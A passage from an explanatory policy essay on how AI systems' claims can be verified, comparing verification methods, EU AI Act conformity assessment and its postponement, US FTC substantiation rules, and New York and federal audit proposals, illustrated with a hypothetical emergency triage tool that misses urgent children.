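|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under contract | The auditor sees the model | The auditor's honesty and skill | Mostly the auditor's time | Claims that need judgement, company records or interviews |
| Sealed hardware | Neither side sees the other's files | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever read the marking code | About 50 times an ordinary GPU run in the 2025 prototype, probably far less on newer GPUs | Large models, secret questions and checks on every reply |
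| Zero-knowledge proof | The company usually sees the questions, and nobody else sees the model | The cryptography and the proving software | Under a second per case for small models, often minutes for large ones | Small models, disputed answers and results that must stay checkable for years |
| Statistical checks | The checker often needs a copy of the model | That any cheating is frequent or large enough to show up | Usually a fraction of an ordinary run | Openly available models and routine monitoring of a service |

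## What regulators require and what they can check

The law can require a company to have some kind of evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to use sealed hardware or a cryptographic proof. Legislators have two main options. The European Union makes a company show that a high-risk AI system meets legal requirements before selling it. American advertising law lets a company start selling without approval, but a regulator can act later if the company made unsupported claims.

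The European design requires evidence on every property the law lists, whether or not the company advertises it. This takes many specialists, who spend much of their time on products that turn out to be fine. The American design requires evidence only for what the company claims. It needs fewer staff because investigators look only at claims that seem doubtful, but customers may have already relied on those claims by the time investigators examine them.

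Suppose a company builds a triage tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. In a study of 40,000 arrivals, 2,000 patients needed immediate treatment, and the tool rated 10 of them as able to wait, a miss rate of 0.5 per cent (with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.85 per cent). But 200 of the 2,000 were children, and they accounted for 6 of the 10 misses. The tool missed 3 per cent of the urgent children and about 0.2 per cent of the urgent adults.

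### The technical file

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. It does the same for a system that is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check. The triage tool probably meets both conditions, since software that guides treatment usually counts as a medical device.

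Before selling such a system, the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. These requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the company must declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The triage company therefore has to make a claim about accuracy.

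The main evidence is the technical file. For the triage tool, it would describe the design, training data, tests, known risks and how nurses can overrule the tool. It would also contain signed, dated test reports and a plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The file must give accuracy for particular groups of patients as well as overall, so the company can't leave out the result for children. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies with fewer than 750 employees can qualify for a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

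### Who assesses the system

For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the company assesses itself. Annex VI of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out the steps. The company verifies its quality management system, compares the technical file with the legal requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the file. No outsider has to review any of this before the sale. A company can therefore wrongly pass itself, by mistake or on purpose, but it must keep records that an inspector can demand later.

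Other systems may need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to do this. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the developer of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can choose self-assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. It needs a notified body if it hasn't applied them fully or if none exist.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard can turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into steps that a company can follow and an assessor can check. Without one, two notified bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same triage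 tool.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep this option only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. A system that is high-risk on both grounds follows the product procedure, so a notified body would normally assess the triage tool. The assessors could then ask whether a warning about children is enough or the company should limit the tool to adults.

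The company usually chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in New York City's hiring audits. Systems under the Commission's AI Office are a partial exception. If one of them needs an outside assessment, the developer still pays, but the Commission assigns the notified body, so the developer can't shop around for a lenient one.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

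The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which mostly stand alone, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to its preamble, this was because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. The regulation specifies which procedure applies to a tool in both classes, but its clause on dates has no rule for such a tool, so a cautious triage company would prepare for the earlier date.

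The Commission originally proposed that the duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support was ready, and on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament). The final law instead fixes the dates. Companies can plan around them, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

Business groups supported a delay, and the Commission estimated that it would save companies between €68 million and €204 million. The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay. The EU had a good reason to wait, because assessments without agreed criteria or enough assessors would have created a lot of paperwork while doing little to protect people. But the delay also means that the people these systems rank and score must wait longer for protection.

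Some will wait much longer, because the duties don't apply to a system design already on the market unless it changes significantly. If the triage company lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without an assessment under the AI Act, though medical device law still applies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to release a product early and then leave it unchanged, even if an update could reduce the misses among children.

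Existing product assessors can check the AI requirements during the transition if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. An organisation that understands heart monitors doesn't necessarily know how to test a language model, and the European Union has created codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body may assess, with separate ones for images, text, generative AI and newer technologies such as agents.

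### Inspection after sale

Market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale, and for the triage tool this would be a national authority. It can demand the technical file and the data, and can ask for the source code if those aren't enough to determine whether the tool complies. It can also order the company to correct or withdraw the tool. These powers matter most for self-assessed systems, because the authority may be the first outsider to read the file.

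The AI Office supervises many systems built by the developer of the general-purpose model they use, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can also order a company to provide access to a system and to preserve data. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover.

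The regulation requires the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the funding to the ordinary budget process. National authorities need staff with similar expertise and have to cover uses ranging from exam marking to medical devices. More evidence doesn't help a regulator that can't assess it, as New York City's weak reviews of hiring audits showed.

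Developers can avoid most of the high-risk duties by concluding that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow task. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register such systems in the EU's database. Consumer and civil rights groups objected, and the final law kept a shorter form of registration. Authorities can therefore see who has claimed the exemption and ask for the reasoning. New York City can't easily do this with employers who decide that its hiring law doesn't cover them.

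### Powers over general-purpose models

General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment. Their developers have had separate duties since August 2025, which include documenting the models and testing the most capable ones for systemic risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the postponement did not change that starting date.

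The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may rely on a code of practice that the Commission has judged adequate, but following the code doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

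If the triage tool runs on another company's model, the Commission supervises the model and the national authority supervises the tool. The triage company still has to show how the tool treats children, and may need help from the model's developer. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other assistance the developer will provide.

### Evidence behind an advertisement

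In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, according to an FTC policy statement attached to a 1984 decision. If an advertisement refers to a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the company needs at least that much proof. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is needed by considering the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would think reasonable. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about health benefits and safety features, which need competent and reliable scientific evidence.

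If the triage company advertises a miss rate in March and runs its first study in June, it has broken the law even if the study confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek, but it won't wait for a company to create evidence it should already have had.

This rule saves the FTC a lot of work because it only has to prove that the company lacked adequate support for its claim, not that the tool misses patients. The FTC asks individual companies for their evidence in private. It used to send the same demands to many companies in an industry at once, but found that this cost more and achieved little extra. Investigators still have to notice the claim, and they need expert help to judge a clinical study.

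The FTC's rule covers only claims that advertisers make, including those a reasonable customer would take an advertisement to imply. An objective claim implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it, and customers rely on that, so publishing the claim without grounds deceives them. According to its separate policy statement on deception, the FTC can also act against misleading omissions.

The triage company might advertise that its tool "misses fewer than 1 in 100 patients who need immediate treatment". The study supports this for all patients combined. But a hospital could reasonably assume that the claim also holds for children, and the company's own results show that it doesn't. If the company adds the word "adult", the claim is well supported and the advertisement needn't mention children. The company could also replace the figure with a promise of "smarter triage", which may be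 too vague to require evidence. Workado's order similarly applies to claims about performance, so Workado could comply by making none.

| | EU AI Act | US advertising rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence must exist | Before the first sale | Before the first advertisement |
| Overall miss rate | In the technical file, with accuracy declared in the instructions | Only if the company states or implies one |
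| Miss rate for children | In the technical file, if the tool is meant for them | Only if a claim covers them or silence would mislead |
| Other records | Data, risks, human oversight, test reports, monitoring plan | Whatever supports the claim |
| First outside check | Usually a notified body, before sale | The FTC, if it investigates |
| Skills the checkers need | Medicine, machine learning and quality management | Advertising law, with experts for the study |

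The table compares only two of the laws that apply to the tool. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must also review many medical devices before they are sold, and European law also punishes misleading advertising. A hospital is better off with both kinds of law in the table, because one makes the company disclose information it might prefer to hide and the other deters it from exaggerating in its other claims.

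### New York's proposal for outside verifiers

Neither design guarantees that an outsider will regularly check what the developers of the most capable models say about catastrophic risk. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bill A11636, would require an annual check. It builds on a state law that makes large developers write and publish a safety framework. Each developer would have to hire a verifier to report whether it had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to assess, and whether its redactions were lawful. The verifier would also compare the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk with the findings.

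The developer would have to provide unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. It couldn't make the verifier's pay depend on the result. Until 2029 it could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that it could choose only verifiers the state had accredited for their expertise and handling of conflicts of interest. The state could also stop verifiers' staff from taking jobs with developers for a period after they leave.

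These terms are better than those in many private contracts, but the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The state could inspect the full report, but the public would get only a summary. The fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost. The fine alone therefore wouldn't deter a rich company from skipping one. The bill went to the Assembly's Committee on Science and Technology on 29 July 2026.

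### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have put forward three main AI proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests or verifies | Main power | Status |
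|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Emergency orders, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

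The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for private verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

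An auditor with good access can check whether a company followed its framework by comparing the framework with the company's records. The licensed verifier would have the much harder task of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two honest verifiers could disagree. The verifier would also have to be willing to report a client, knowing that the government might then suspend the client's model.

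None of this would produce evidence about the triage tool's misses. Even if the tool ran on a frontier model, the verifier would examine risks such as help with weapons and loss of control, not whether the tool leaves sick children in the waiting room.

### Private verifiers or government inspectors

Supporters of licensed verifiers mainly value flexibility. Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports support from OpenAI, which would itself be audited.

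Critics doubt that the verifiers would be independent or numerous enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select, and proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* (2026), from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of assessors could delay new companies. It also reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review because he considers outside audits insufficient. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July version of the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards.

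Trahan has since changed the second of these. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her November revision would leave stronger state laws in force, so New York could still adopt its own bill. The technology industry wants a single set of national rules because a developer could otherwise face different audits in different states.

Government inspectors, which the SAFE AI Act proposes, wouldn't depend on developers for future fees. But the government would have to compete for scarce experts with the companies it inspects, and most of the proposed measures would take 18 months to start. Having someone else do the testing also doesn't improve the methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment should reduce conflicts of interest, but stresses how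 hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. It would probably be more promising to have private specialists do most of the testing and a public body assign them and spot-check their work.

Congress has little time to settle this before its term ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, where most contested bills need 60 votes. The White House is moving faster. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before Congress sets any rules for licensing auditors.
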